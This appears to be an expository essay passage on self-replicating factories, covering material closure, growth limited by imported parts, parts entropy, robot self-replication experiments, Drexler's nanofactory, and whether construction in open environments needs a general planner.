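Microchips come first on most lists of vitamin parts because they are light but the equipment for making them is heavy. George Friedman, research director of the Space Studies Institute, noted that producing a few ounces of chips takes many tons of equipment. Freitas and Merkle put the weight ratio at about 35,000 to one, though they expect factories that build with individual molecules to avoid the problem. As long as there are only a few factories to supply, shipping chips is far cheaper than shipping a chip plant.

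Opinions differ on whether a self-replicating factory could ever include a chip plant. The NASA group allowed about 7 tons for one. Ellery, in *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?*, called a modern plant "totally infeasible" as part of a self-replicating system, since it costs around 10 billion and uses some thirty different physical and chemical processes. Ellery proposed building control circuits from simpler components and considered relays and vacuum tubes for computing. The two estimates are partly about different chips, since chips were much simpler in 1980, when the NASA group made its estimate. A factory doesn't need the most advanced chips for tasks such as opening a valve.

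Relays and vacuum tubes could run a fixed control program, but not a modern AI system. Ellery accepts that without a chip plant the factory has to give up present-day computers and software. Complete closure is therefore easier with narrow control, because a general AI system on site would require the factory either to make chips, which is the hardest problem in matter closure, or to keep importing them.

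Parts other than chips are also hard to make. RepRap, an open-source 3D printer meant to reproduce itself, makes only about half its own parts, and people have to assemble them. Ellery thinks a machine that could print a complete electric motor could print almost any other machine, because lathes, mills, pumps and robot arms are largely arrangements of motors. But the plastic parts of Ellery's first printed motor produced too much friction for it to work properly. A metal version turned, but only about once per second. For the next version, Ellery returned to a conventional motor design and was still working out how to print its core from alternating layers of steel and plastic.

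### When one input runs short

Let closure, c, be the fraction of a factory's mass that existing factories can make. A new factory needs imports for the remaining 1 − c of its mass, so each imported ton supports 1/(1 − c) tons of factory. That is 10 tons at 90% closure, 25 at 96% and 100 at 99%. Friedman likewise calculated that 96% closure would cut the mass people had to send to the Moon by a factor of 25.

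The multiplier makes partial closure look very attractive, but it doesn't reveal what happens when deliveries stop growing. Imagine 100-ton factories that can each build a copy in a year, with 4 tons of vitamin parts needed for every copy. A supplier on Earth delivers 40 tons a year. However many factories there are, they can add no more than ten a year:

new factories per year = the smaller of N and 40/4

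where N is the number of factories at the start of the year. The limit makes no difference at first:

| Year | Factories with unlimited vitamin parts | Factories with 40 tons a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 26 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 76 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 176 |

Growth switches from exponential to linear in the fifth year. Saving unused deliveries from the early years would help only a little, since ten years of deliveries total 400 tons, enough for 100 new factories. Raising closure to 99% would allow forty new factories a year, but growth would still become linear. To keep the factories doubling, the supplier would have to double its deliveries every year, reaching 2,048 tons in the tenth year.

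Linear growth can still be very useful. Freitas and Merkle report a calculation that a 100-ton lunar plant that never replicated would take 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells. If each factory in the example could make cells at the lunar plant's rate, and the cells needed no vitamin parts, the limited system would finish in about 39 years. Unlimited doubling would cut this to about 14 years. The limit rules out the most startling growth figures, such as matching the world's industrial output within a few decades, but allows a large industry. It also lets whoever supplies the chips stop the expansion by withholding them.

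In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (2016), Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues propose raising closure step by step before the limit becomes a problem. They would start with 7.7 tons of equipment that cannot replicate itself, about 5% of it electronics by mass. These machines would build a cruder second generation, 2.5 times as heavy because of its poor materials, and later generations would become more sophisticated. The share of electronics made on the Moon would rise from 90% in the third generation to 95%, 99% and finally 100% in the sixth. In one version of the model, the whole process takes 12 tons of deliveries. If the industry never becomes able to make chips, the mass people must launch keeps growing exponentially.

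Metzger and colleagues don't expect each factory to contain everything. One site could make chips for the whole Moon, so the industry wouldn't need a heavy chip plant until it was large enough to justify the weight. Closure would then require only that the network of sites as a whole make every part, just as a cell can copy itself although no single ribosome can build a cell.

Metzger and colleagues also specify how intelligent the machines must be, using a scale by the roboticist Hans Moravec. People on Earth steer the early generations by remote control. The robots then progress from lizard level, which means recognising objects well enough to handle them, to mouse level, which means learning from success and failure. Monkey level adds a mental model of the world, and human level adds abstract reasoning. They write that mouse level is enough to complete the process on the Moon, although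 their plan lists monkey-like machines for the sixth generation. Either way, lunar industry reaches full closure without human-level AI. This is an assumption, because their model calculates mass, energy and production time, and would give the same results if running the factories required human-level AI.

### Does the industrial economy prove closure possible?

A system of machines that makes all its own parts already exists. Friedman called the factories of the United States "an existence proof", because together they can produce more factories, "or where else did they come from?" The world economy is a safer example, since American factories import machines and materials. It shows that matter and energy closure are possible at the scale of a planet, but not that they are possible in a 100-ton system.

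It is also weaker evidence about automation than about machinery, because people supply the economy's information closure. They schedule work, notice faults, repair machines and work out how to make what is missing. Even the highly automated MIT design had a crew of 440, including 170 maintenance and repair workers but only 50 machine operators. Freitas and Merkle report that participants in workshops held by the Space Studies Institute between 1978 and 1980 judged total machine autonomy "uneconomical and unnecessary", since people on Earth could control many of the jobs by radio and video. The participants thought the repairman would be the one indispensable person in space.

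Freitas and Merkle consider the objection that the economy is not a good proof of closure because it would soon end if people stopped having children. The first of their two replies is that if medicine eliminated ageing, people who never had children could keep the economy going indefinitely. This answers the worry about a dying workforce, but factories would still depend on human workers.

Their second, better reply is that a manufacturing economy that produces all its own structure is self-replicating, whether people or machines control it. This fits the usual meaning of self-replication. Freitas and Merkle point out that a machine could even copy itself without an onboard computer or memory, by following instructions sent one at a time from outside. Similarly, Friedman recommended keeping the designs of space factories with scientists and engineers on Earth.

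But the reply only settles whether to call such a system self-replicating. The term would cover both an economy with a billion workers and an otherwise identical one run entirely by software. The reply doesn't establish whether software could do everything the workers do, or whether it would have to be general or agentic to do so. If software couldn't do all of that work, human attention would be another vitamin part, and Ellery expects human intervention to become impractical as the population of machines grows rapidly.

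Freitas and Merkle also cite the many computer viruses and artificial-life programs that copy themselves without human control as proof that artificial replicators can achieve information closure. But these programs run on computers that people built, power and repair, and none has had to deal with physical faults such as a blocked furnace or a worn bearing.

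## Running production in arranged surroundings

A factory that can make all its own parts still needs a person or machine to start each operation at the right moment, check the result and deal with faults. Manufacturers have long made this job easier by arranging the workplace so that the controller has little to work out. Every bottling plant does this, and the Moon factory does it on a large scale with its basalt floor and radio beacons.

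### Removing variety

If a machine has to bolt metal brackets to a frame and the brackets arrive in a heap, it has to find one, work out which way up it is, pick it up and turn it round. An engineer can remove most of that work by fixturing, which means holding the part in a known position. The bracket may sit on a plate with one thick pin and one thin pin, which fit its two holes only one way round. The machine can then repeat the same movement for every bracket. Industrial robots can return to the same position to within about a tenth of a millimetre for thousands of hours, but this only helps if the parts vary just as little.

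Sequencing fixes the order of the steps and the condition for starting each one. For example, a switch under the plate closes when a bracket is in place, and the controller then lowers the screwdriver. Feedback compares a measurement with a target and corrects the difference. Bolts vary slightly in length and thread, so a fixed number of turns would leave some loose and strip others. Stopping the screwdriver at a set torque avoids both problems, and the controller doesn't have to identify why one bolt was stiffer than another.

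The brackets still have to get from the heap to the pins. The traditional solution is the bowl feeder. *Geometry and Part Feeding* (van der Stappen, Berretty and colleagues) describes it as a vibrating bowl with a spiral metal track. The vibration makes parts climb the track, where wipers, grooves and traps send any part in the wrong position back into the bowl. The parts that reach the top all face the same way. The bowl has no sensors, and a part that falls back climbs again later.

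People supplied the intelligence when they designed the shape of the track. Designing a bowl for one kind of part typically takes a month of trial and error. A product with a thousand different parts, each needing its own bowl, would take more than eighty years of design work. A factory meant to make almost anything cannot spread such costs over millions of identical products, as a phone manufacturer can.

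Software can do some of this design work. When a flat jaw pushes a flat part, the part turns until one of its edges lies against the jaw, so a rectangle can end up in only four orientations. Further pushes from directions chosen by the software can bring an irregular part to a single orientation, even if its starting orientation is unknown. The number of pushes needed grows at most in proportion to the number of corners, and long thin parts usually need fewer than nearly round ones.

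Van der Stappen and colleagues applied the same geometry to conveyor belts. They proved that for any flat part with straight edges, some row of fixed fences along the belt will turn it to the same final angle every time, and they gave an algorithm that finds the shortest row. The proof ignores friction, and solid parts that can land on any face need a more elaborate arrangement of tilted plates. The fences work without a controller, and the algorithm is a narrow tool in Karnofsky's sense because it takes the shape of a part and returns a layout for people to build.

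### Parts entropy

Sanderson (1984), in *Parts entropy methods for robotic assembly system design*, proposed a way to measure how much disorder an assembly system has to remove. Parts entropy is the uncertainty about a part's position and orientation over many repetitions of the same task. If the part can be in several states with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

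When all W states are equally likely, this reduces to log₂ W. Each bit removed halves the number of possibilities.

Suppose a flat part lies somewhere on a bench one metre square, always with the same face up, and the machine needs to know its position to the nearest millimetre and its angle to the nearest degree. There are 1,000 × 1,000 × 360 possibilities, or 28.4 bits.

| Situation | Possible states | Parts entropy |
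|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on the bench, at any angle | 360,000,000 | 28.4 bits |
| The same, but the part is square | 90,000,000 | 26.4 bits |
| In a region 10 cm square, at any angle | 3,600,000 | 21.8 bits |
| Located by a camera to within a 4 mm square and 4 degrees | 64 | 6 bits |
| Held in a fixture | 1 | 0 bits |

A square part looks the same after every quarter turn, so only a quarter of its possible angles are distinct. The camera removes 22.4 bits of entropy without moving anything. In Sanderson's terms, the entropy remaining after a measurement is H(X|Y) = H(X) − I(X;Y), where X is the part's state, Y is the sensor reading and I(X;Y) is the information the reading gives about the part's state. Engineers can therefore compare a fixture, a container and a camera on the same scale, and combine them as they like.

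The product's design also affects how hard it is to assemble. Chirikjian (2022), in *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, measures the difficulty of assembly as the difference between the entropy of the loose part and the entropy that the finished assembly tolerates. If a slot accepts the part anywhere within a 4 mm square and 4 degrees, the camera in the table already locates the part precisely enough. Symmetry also makes assembly easier. A cube fits a cubic hole in 24 ways, which reduces the difficulty by 4.6 bits, and a ball fits a round socket in any orientation.

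Even crude handling can remove a lot of disorder. Chirikjian suggests that a self-replicating robot could push a part into a bowl or put a cage around it before trying to pick it up. For a disc of radius r in a round bowl of radius R, the range of possible positions and angles is proportional to (R − r)². Halving the gap between disc and bowl therefore removes two bits of disorder, and the robot can do this without knowing where the disc is.

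Parts entropy covers only the variation that somebody has included in the probabilities. A spanner left on the bench could stop the machine, yet it would not appear in the calculation. The measure is useful in a structured environment because the engineer can list what varies, but the engineer cannot tell from the measure whether the list is incomplete.

### Robots that copied themselves

Konrad Zuse tried to build a self-reproducing system by reducing variety in this way. According to *More Recent Developments*, he began building an automatic assembly machine called the SRS72, using modules made of standardised parts, but abandoned it in 1974, apparently before it worked. Later groups succeeded on a smaller scale by supplying their robots with ready-made parts.

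In 2002 and 2003, Jackrit Suthakorn, the high school student Andrew Cushing and Gregory Chirikjian built a wheeled robot at Johns Hopkins University that could assemble copies of itself. The robot had four parts: a controller, a left tread, a right tread, and a unit containing the gripper and sensors. The experimenters placed a second set at known positions on a two-by-three-metre surface and painted lines between them. Freitas and Merkle reproduce the robot's full 24-step procedure.

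The robot followed a line to the right tread, closed its gripper, turned until it detected another line and followed that to the new controller. A silver spot marked where to stop. It pushed the tread into place, with magnets and shaped blocks helping to align it, then fetched the other two parts in the same way. The whole process took 135 seconds. Twenty seconds after completion, the copy switched itself on, drove to the starting point and was ready to build the next one. In more than twenty trials there were a few slight grasping errors, which Suthakorn blamed on badly placed parts.

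The robot could navigate without a map because it followed a painted line, which only required checking whether a sensor detected blue. It didn't need much of a computer either. *Robotic Self-Replication in a Structured Environment without Computer Control* (Eno, Mace and colleagues, 2007) describes how Chirikjian's group later replaced the microprocessor with simple electronic components spread through the robot. The group's other 2007 prototype, described in Lee and Chirikjian's *Robotic self-replication*, assembled six subsystems in a partially structured environment.

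Zykov, Mytilinaios, Adams and their colleague Hod Lipson at Cornell University took a different approach and built a robot entirely out of identical cubes (*Self-reproducing machines*, 2005). Each cube is about four inches wide and split along a diagonal so that its halves can swivel (*Researchers build a robot that can reproduce*, 2005). Electromagnets on the faces let cubes attach and detach, and each cube contains the complete program for replication.

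A robot built as a tower of four cubes bent over and set its top cube on the table. The remaining three cubes then fetched new ones and stacked them on the first. One tower cannot reach over another of the same height, so the unfinished copy helped by moving its own cubes. Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves* reports that a copy took two and a half minutes. The table supplied the power, and people kept refilling the feeding stations with cubes that already contained a motor and a microprocessor.

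Chirikjian told Weiss, a reporter for *Science News*, that the Cornell robot assembled complex parts in a trivial way, and that it would be impressive to start with simple parts instead. The criticism is fair, though it applies almost as well to the robot from Johns Hopkins, which was given a complete controller. Like Freitas and Merkle's ratio for replicating programs, Chirikjian's "degree of self-replication" compares the whole with its parts. It divides the complexity of the whole by that of a part. If we count each cube as one unit, the Cornell robot scores 4. Chirikjian's rough estimates are tens or hundreds for the artificial replicators built so far, and perhaps millions for a bacterium. The result depends heavily on how one measures complexity. Where parts differ greatly, Chirikjian recommends dividing by the most complex one, so a single bought-in microprocessor keeps the score low.

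### Parts in random positions

A third group, Saul Griffith and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used parts whose positions were not known in advance. *Machines making other machines* (Levine, 2005) describes small robotic blocks that slid about at random on a cushion of air as the table beneath them shook. Each block had hooks, sensors that identified its neighbours, and a program specifying which blocks to hold on to. *Self-replicating (macro-)bots* divides the process into recognition, when two suitable blocks collide and latch, and error correction, when wrongly joined blocks separate.

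The blocks copied a string of 0s and 1s, much as a new strand of DNA forms on a template strand. According to Griffith's thesis, *Growing Machines*, individual blocks did not assemble until someone introduced a string to copy. Griffith also worked out how a string of tiles could fold into a solid shape, though the air table demonstrated only the copying. The thesis proposes that four kinds of tile, with seven internal states each, would be enough to copy any three-dimensional structure by copying its string and then folding the copy.

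These blocks had a high parts entropy, and no planner, camera or robot arm reduced it. The blocks collided at random, and the rules programmed into them determined which ones stayed joined. The experimenters had put the order into the parts instead of their arrangement on the table, since every block needed its own sensors and program. They also relied on the table holding nothing but blocks. The same is true of the robot in Kaloutsakis and Chirikjian (2011), *A stochastic self-replicating robot capable of hierarchical assembly*, which moved at random through "a sea of stock modules" and turned them into replicas. The paper calls this an unstructured environment, but only the positions of the modules were unstructured.

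| Demonstration | What people supplied | Where the parts were | Time per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suthakorn, Cushing and Chirikjian | Four complete subsystems, painted lines | Known positions | 135 seconds |
| Zykov and colleagues | Cubes with motors and microprocessors, power | Feeding stations | About 150 seconds |
| Lee and Chirikjian | Six subsystems | Partly arranged | Not given |
| Griffith and colleagues | Programmed blocks, a shaking air table | Random positions | Not given |
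| Kaloutsakis and Chirikjian | Ready-made modules | Random positions | Not given |

None of these machines made any parts. They are good evidence that assembling a copy can be simple, but they do not solve the harder problem of closure. Chirikjian explains why simple assembly and closure are difficult to combine. A more complex robot can work with simpler parts, or even raw materials, but then there is more of it to reproduce.

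### Ten thousand steps

Occasional failures are acceptable for a robot with 24 steps, but a factory needs far more steps, and small risks add up as copying errors do on a long tape. If n independent steps each fail with probability p, the chance that all of them succeed is again (1 − p)ⁿ, or about 37% for 10,000 steps that each succeed 99.99% of the time.

Suppose the machine can fix some faults immediately by following a local rule. If the gripper closes on nothing, it opens and closes again. If a bolt jams, the screwdriver backs it out, drops it in a scrap bin and takes another. If such rules fix a fraction f of all faults, the chance of finishing rises to (1 − p(1 − f))ⁿ. Fixing nine faults in ten raises the chance from 37% to about 90%.

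The last column below shows how this affects growth if every machine tries to build one copy per round, each copy takes 10,000 steps, and a failed attempt wastes the round but leaves the parent undamaged.

| Faults fixed by local rules | Chance of finishing 10,000 steps | Average number of machines after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 23 |
| 9 in 10 | 90% | 629 |
| 99 in 100 | 99% | 974 |
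| All | 100% | 1,024 |

A few simple rules therefore produce most of the benefit. Fixing every fault instead of nine in ten adds much less, because a growing population of machines can absorb some losses. A single production line that has to keep running can tolerate fewer unfixed faults. At one step per second, a line that fixes nine faults in ten still stops about once every 28 hours. To have a 90% chance of running for thirty days without stopping, it would have to fix all but about one in 2,500 faults.

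Real faults are also not independent. A worn drill spoils every hole it makes, so a rule that responds to a bad hole by drilling another just wastes material. Factories count how many holes each drill has made, replace it on schedule and measure samples of the output. These are fixed rules too, but somebody had to foresee that drills wear out.

Some repairs don't require a diagnosis. Lipson suggested that a robot built from modules could replace a defective one with a spare, and that a mission to Mars could carry a supply of spares. Swapping a module is the same operation whether its motor has burned out or its wiring has cracked, so the repair system needs to detect only that the module has failed. This removes much of the variety from the repair job, but it requires carrying or making complete spares.

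Errors can also build up over generations. Chirikjian gives the example of a mould used to make a casting, which is then used to make the next mould, with each round adding random flaws. If the original part was symmetrical, the factory can compare its sides and correct a flaw that appears on only one. Chirikjian still expected artificial replicators to lose function eventually, but thought that increasing the original equipment 10- to 100-fold before they stopped would be a tremendous result.

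Local rules don't cover faults that nobody foresaw. In a structured environment the line can usually stop safely and wait, so a rare fault delays production but doesn't have to cause a disaster. A person can then look at the problem, perhaps from another continent. A general AI system could do the same job by recommending a repair for someone to approve. Whether handling faults this way is cheap depends on how often they occur.

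### How far factories run without people

Factories described as automated often rely on people to arrange the surroundings. Assembly Magazine's *Robotic Parts Feeding* describes a "fully automated" mobile phone assembly line that the robot company Stäubli helped build. Automatic handlers bring trays of parts to the robots and take the empty trays away, but people load the trays by hand, dozens at a time. In Sanderson's terms, these workers remove the parts entropy before the robots start. Because they can work in batches, the line can run unattended for a while.

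Robots also help build robots in some factories. FANUC, a Japanese manufacturer, has used its own robots in robot production for decades. UBTECH, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, planned in 2026 to make 10,000 robots a year in Liuzhou, at a rate of one every ten minutes. At that pace, 10,000 robots would take about 210 eight-hour shifts, so the line would not need to run overnight.

Such figures measure output and provide little evidence of how independently a factory runs. A line could produce a robot every ten minutes with people doing all the assembly. Even a factory where robots assemble other robots is far from self-replication if it buys its motors, bearings and chips from suppliers, and if people install its machines, repair them and retool the line for each new model.

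The opposite combination is also possible. Freitas and Merkle point to Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, begun in 1918, which came close to making every part of a car from raw materials. Iron ore, coal and rubber came in at one end, a hundred miles of internal railway moved materials around the site, and finished cars left at the other end. River Rouge had very little of what we would now call automation, and its workers controlled the production.

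### The nanofactory

The extreme case of arranged surroundings is the nanofactory, a proposed fixed factory that would use machines to place molecules and build products from them. No one has built one. Drexler set out a technical design in *Nanosystems* (1992), and Freitas and Merkle summarise it. The factory would take in a solution of small molecules, and a mechanism at the entrance would sort and orient them. Conveyors would then carry workpieces past rows of specialised devices, each repeating the same operation.

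Mills would first make building blocks up to about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Robot arms would join the blocks into larger ones, and bigger, slower arms would join those, through ten stages in all. Drexler called this convergent assembly. A system weighing about a kilogram would produce a kilogram of goods in about an hour. If it could make all its own components, it could also copy itself in about an hour, although no single arm in it could copy itself.

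One of these arms would contain about 4 million atoms in about 50 parts. It is designed to place a million atoms per second, so it could place its own mass in about 4 seconds. Freitas and Merkle compare this with a chip-making machine, which they estimate would need 24 days to produce its own weight in chips. If arms placed every atom, about a gram of them could make a kilogram of product per hour. Most of the factory's mass would therefore be used for other jobs, such as holding, moving and joining things.

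Control would be simple because the design removes variation from the materials as they enter the factory. Molecules of the same kind are identical, so parts don't vary in size. Once a device grips a molecule, the molecule's position stays known until it becomes part of the product, and molecules are never jumbled together again. An arm could therefore follow a list of movements without sensory feedback. Drexler also expected small inaccuracies to disappear, because at this scale a bond either forms or doesn't.

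Heat could still shake a molecule into the wrong place. Drexler designed the arms to be short and thick so that they would be stiff, and proposed an error rate of one in a trillion. At that rate, only about four arms in a million would contain a misplaced atom. But a cube of diamond a thousandth of a millimetre across has about 176 billion atoms, so roughly one block in six would have a flaw, and a kilogram of diamond would have about 50 trillion flaws. Drexler's popular account is therefore too optimistic in saying that large products would have "just a few atoms out of place". The factory would have to either tolerate flaws or test its blocks and reject the bad ones, which it could do by following a fixed rule.

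### Would it work?

Szabo (1994), in *Nanotechnology, Self-Reproduction & Agile Manufacturing*, objected that Drexler had not shown that such a machine could copy itself. Drexler based his estimate of replication time on how many ways the arms could move and how fast. Szabo credited the engineer Tim May with observing that counting operations is much easier than designing a machine that performs perhaps trillions of them in a row without error. Szabo compared designing such a machine to designing the metabolism of a bacterium, with mechanical operations added to the chemical ones.

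Szabo also doubted that a solution had to exist. Diamond-like parts simplify the design problem but leave fewer designs to choose from. There might be no arrangement of, say, 10 million carbon atoms that can copy itself. One awkward part could require a more complicated arm, which would have more parts to place, and supplying the last 1% of the parts might add more parts that the system could not make than it eliminated. Szabo expected a trade-off between generality and speed, in which very fast molecular machines would make a limited class of products and could not replicate.

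The claim that no design may exist is strongest against a tiny self-contained replicator. A one-kilogram nanofactory would have around 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, which leaves far more room for specialised machines. May's point applies to a factory of any size, since nobody has specified every operation from feedstock to finished factory. Neither objection is a reason to think the factory would need intelligence while running. A clever controller won't supply a machine that the design lacks, and a controller running a working design can follow a list of operations.

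A nanofactory could also be useful without copying itself. Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* compares two versions that can make exactly the same products. The first makes tiny blocks from simple chemicals such as acetylene, then assembles them. The second only assembles blocks bought in cassettes, so it does perhaps a tenth of the work. Yet the second could copy itself fairly easily if its designers built it entirely from blocks, while the first might need a hundred times as much machinery before it could make its own block-making equipment. A factory's ability to copy itself is therefore a poor guide to how capable it is.

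In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler had imagined more independent machines called "assemblers", robots the size of bacteria that could build products and copies of themselves. He also described what might happen if they could move around, feed on living matter and replicate without limit, a scenario that became known as grey goo. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Drexler and Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued that free-living replicators were unnecessary. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler wrote that systems without self-replicating machines would be simpler and more efficient.

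*Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths*, a 2004 Institute of Physics press release, argues that simple robot arms in a larger factory can do the work of free-floating robots without each carrying its own instructions, fuel supply and means of moving. An arm taken out of the factory would be inert. The factory itself would be no more mobile than a desktop printer, and it could build nothing without purified raw materials. Someone could still deliberately engineer a runaway replicator, but this would be difficult and would not happen by accident.

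This is a strong case that large-scale molecular manufacturing would not need machines that operate in the open world. The case depends on people continuing to supply the purified materials and choose the products. Phoenix thought the choice of products was the more serious danger, because a convenient factory that never replicates could still produce weapons in unprecedented quantities and lead to an arms race or a war.

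## Building where nothing has been arranged

A robot laying basalt slabs at the edge of the Moon factory has to work on unlevelled ground, without fixtures to hold things in place. It may meet a buried boulder, a slope that gives way or the wreck of another robot. Mining, site preparation and outdoor repairs all involve work like this, and the case for a general planner looks stronger here than on a prepared production line.

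### The argument for a planner

The argument has five steps:

1. In an open world, a machine may face more situations than anyone can list.
2. If nobody can list the situations, nobody can store a response to each one.
3. The machine must therefore work out its responses as situations arise.
4. To work out a response, it has to predict the results of different actions with a world model and choose the action that best serves a goal.
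5. Since the situations may be of any kind, the world model and the planner have to be general.

If all five steps are correct, a machine that builds in an open world either is an agentic general intelligence or depends on one.

AI researchers debated the early steps in 1989. Marcel Schoppers had proposed giving robots a "universal plan", which pairs every situation with an action, much like the gigantic table that could in principle run a factory. Ginsberg replied with a counting argument in *Universal Planning*. A robot with n independent yes-or-no sensors can face 2ⁿ situations, so one with forty sensors can face about 1.1 trillion. Writing one table entry per second would take about 35,000 years, and each extra sensor would double that time.

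A circuit might be more compact than a table, so Ginsberg counted circuits too. With n sensors, there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible plans for a single yes-or-no decision. There are at most 16^g × (g + n)^(2g+1) circuits with g gates, because there are 16 types of gate, and each gate's two inputs and the final output can connect to any of g + n signals. When g is small, there are far fewer circuits than plans, so most plans need a larger circuit. With 40 sensors, most plans need at least 15 billion gates, which would fit on a large modern chip. With 60 sensors, they need about 700,000 times as many.

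Ginsberg concluded that a robot in an uncertain world has to observe, then think, before it acts. In one example, a baby keeps moving the blocks that a person is trying to stack. The person might start carrying two blocks at once, or shut the baby in the bathroom. The best choice may even depend on whose baby it is, and nobody would think to include that in a table about blocks.

But Ginsberg did not claim that stored responses are useless. It may well be practical to store a response for every reasonably likely event. When something less likely happens, the robot must either make a new plan or remain limited by what its designers foresaw.

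### Rules that combine

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, objected that the count applies only to arbitrary plans, where the right action in one situation gives no clue to the right action in a similar one. The counting argument would also show that computers cannot process images, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Real tasks have structure that a designer can use.

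Suppose the forty sensors are fault lights on forty machines, and the right response to each light is to restart that machine. Forty rules then cover all 1.1 trillion combinations, because each rule works regardless of the other lights. If restarting several machines together would overload the power supply, one more rule can make the restarts happen one at a time. The number of rules grows as the faults interact in more ways. Ginsberg's count applies to the extreme case, where every combination needs its own rule.

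Ginsberg had offered a puzzle as a hard case for universal plans: stacking nine labelled blocks to spell "fruitcake", with more than 9! (362,880) possible starting arrangements. Chapman spent a day writing a program called Blockhead that solved a harder version with 45 blocks and about 10⁵⁶ arrangements. Its control circuit had only 152 gates. Blockhead copies a model stack by moving five markers around an image of the scene:

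1. It puts a marker on any block, moves it down to the table and then moves it right until it reaches the bottom of the last stack, which is the model.
2. It finds another block with the same letter and marks it.
3. If anything is on top of that block, it moves the obstructing blocks to the table one by one.
4. It puts the block on the new stack, moves the first marker up one block in the model and repeats the process until it runs out of blocks to copy.

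Blockhead has no world model. It never records where all the blocks are, because most of their positions don't matter. When it clears a pile off the block it needs, it ignores the letters on the blocks in the pile. Each rule therefore covers an enormous number of arrangements. Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, similarly argued for storing reactions to classes of situations, which uses more memory but saves time when the robot has to act.

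Blockhead's task was easier because it read the block positions directly from a simulation instead of a camera. Chapman also conceded that Pengi, a more capable program with the same design, worked in only one domain, did not improve with practice and could not recognize some new situations. Neither program could come up with the idea of shutting the door on the baby.

There are also limits to how far rules can compress a plan. According to *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false, no universal plan that is both compact and quick to use can guarantee even a weak form of completeness across planning problems in general. Some problems would then need a lot of storage or a lot of computation. The result doesn't show that levelling ground or clearing boulders is such a problem, and anyone trying to prove that paving robots need a planner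 would have to show that it is.

### How many responses a controller needs

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby took a more general approach to control in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Ashby imagined a game in which the world picks a disturbance, a controller picks a response, and the two together determine the outcome. The variety of each is the number of different forms it can take, measured here in bits. If the same response to two different disturbances always gives two different outcomes, then

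V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

This is the law of requisite variety. If a machine faces 64 kinds of disturbance (6 bits) and its controller has 8 responses (3 bits), at least 8 different outcomes (3 bits) will occur, however well the controller chooses. To get the same outcome every time, the controller needs 64 responses.

Passive protection reduces the number of possible outcomes. A tortoise's shell turns many different blows into the same harmless result without the tortoise responding. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* accounts for this by subtracting a further term, K, for buffering. If a dust cover on the machine reduces the variety by 2 bits, the controller with 8 responses can reduce the outcomes to 2.

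Ashby's law sets the minimum number of responses a controller needs for a given degree of control. An open world contains many disturbances, which raises that minimum, but the minimum is the same for a planner, a lookup table and a set of rules. A brilliant planner with one on-off switch still has only two responses. The law can show that a robot needs more tools or more ways of moving, but not that it needs a world model.

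Ashby also explained how a small controller can cope with what looks like unlimited variety. Suppose a heated water bath suffers 400 disturbances in a year, each of which is a cold draught, sunshine or a cold object dropped into the water. There are 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹⁹¹, which is far too many to plan for separately. Yet three rules, one for each kind of disturbance, are enough. Ashby called such a regularity a constraint, and noted that discovering one can make an apparently impossible control problem solvable. An engineer who designs a fixture imposes a constraint on the workplace, whereas a designer who builds for an open world has to find constraints that are already there.

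Some organisms manage with very few responses. In Principia Cybernetica Web's example, a bacterium looking for food can only speed up or slow down its random movement. It keeps moving when conditions are bad and slows down when they are good. This is normally enough to find food and avoid poisons, without identifying the poison or predicting where the food will be.

### Builders that do not plan

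Plants build in places that nobody has prepared. An oak uses sunlight to make wood, leaves and acorns from air, water and minerals in the soil. Its shoots grow towards light, its roots branch where there is water, and dormant buds can replace a broken branch. These are local responses to local conditions, and no part of the tree compares different ways the whole tree could grow.

Termites do something closer to construction work. Harvard SEAS's *Robotic construction crew needs no foreman* (2014) describes a mound in Namibia that rises eight feet above an underground nest. Building it takes a year, during which many of the termites die and wind and rain erode the structure. The termites coordinate through stigmergy, each responding to changes that others have made to the structure, so they need no foreman or shared picture of the finished mound.

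Harvard researchers used the same principle in TERMES, a team of small climbing robots that build with foam bricks. Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal (2014), in *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team*, explain how it works. A user specifies a structure, and a computer turns it into a map that gives the final height of each stack of bricks and a one-way direction of travel between neighbouring stacks. Every robot gets the same map and runs the same short program. It fetches a brick, walks around the structure to the entrance, climbs on and follows the one-way paths. It may leave its brick on a stack if three conditions hold:

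- The stack is below its final height.
- Every neighbouring stack on the way in is either taller or already finished.
- Every neighbouring stack on the way out is the same height, unless the finished step between them will be too high to climb anyway.

The robot then moves one stack further and puts the brick on the stack it has just left.

For example, a planned row of three stacks might have final heights of 1, 2 and 1, with a starting brick already filling the first. The first robot adds a brick to the middle stack. The next robot can't add another there because the third stack is still empty, so it puts its brick on the third stack. A final brick then completes the middle one. If the second robot had ignored the rule and raised the middle stack first, it would have created a two-brick drop that blocked the robots' path, because they can only climb or descend one brick at a time.

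Werfel and colleagues proved that any number of robots following these rules will complete any structure for which the computer can find a valid map. No robot needs information about what the others are doing. The Wyss Institute, a Harvard research centre involved in the project, reports that the robots can recover from unexpected changes to the structure and that the rest keep working if one breaks down. In one demonstration, three robots built a staircase four blocks high, according to National Geographic's *Inspired by Swarming Termites, Robots Can Build Without Supervision*.

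The computer still does some searching before construction starts. It tries out directions of travel and backtracks whenever it creates a loop or a stack that robots can't enter and leave. In the worst case, the search time grows exponentially with the number of stacks, though typical structures are much easier. The computer is a narrow tool that returns a traffic map, and the robots don't need to repeat the search.

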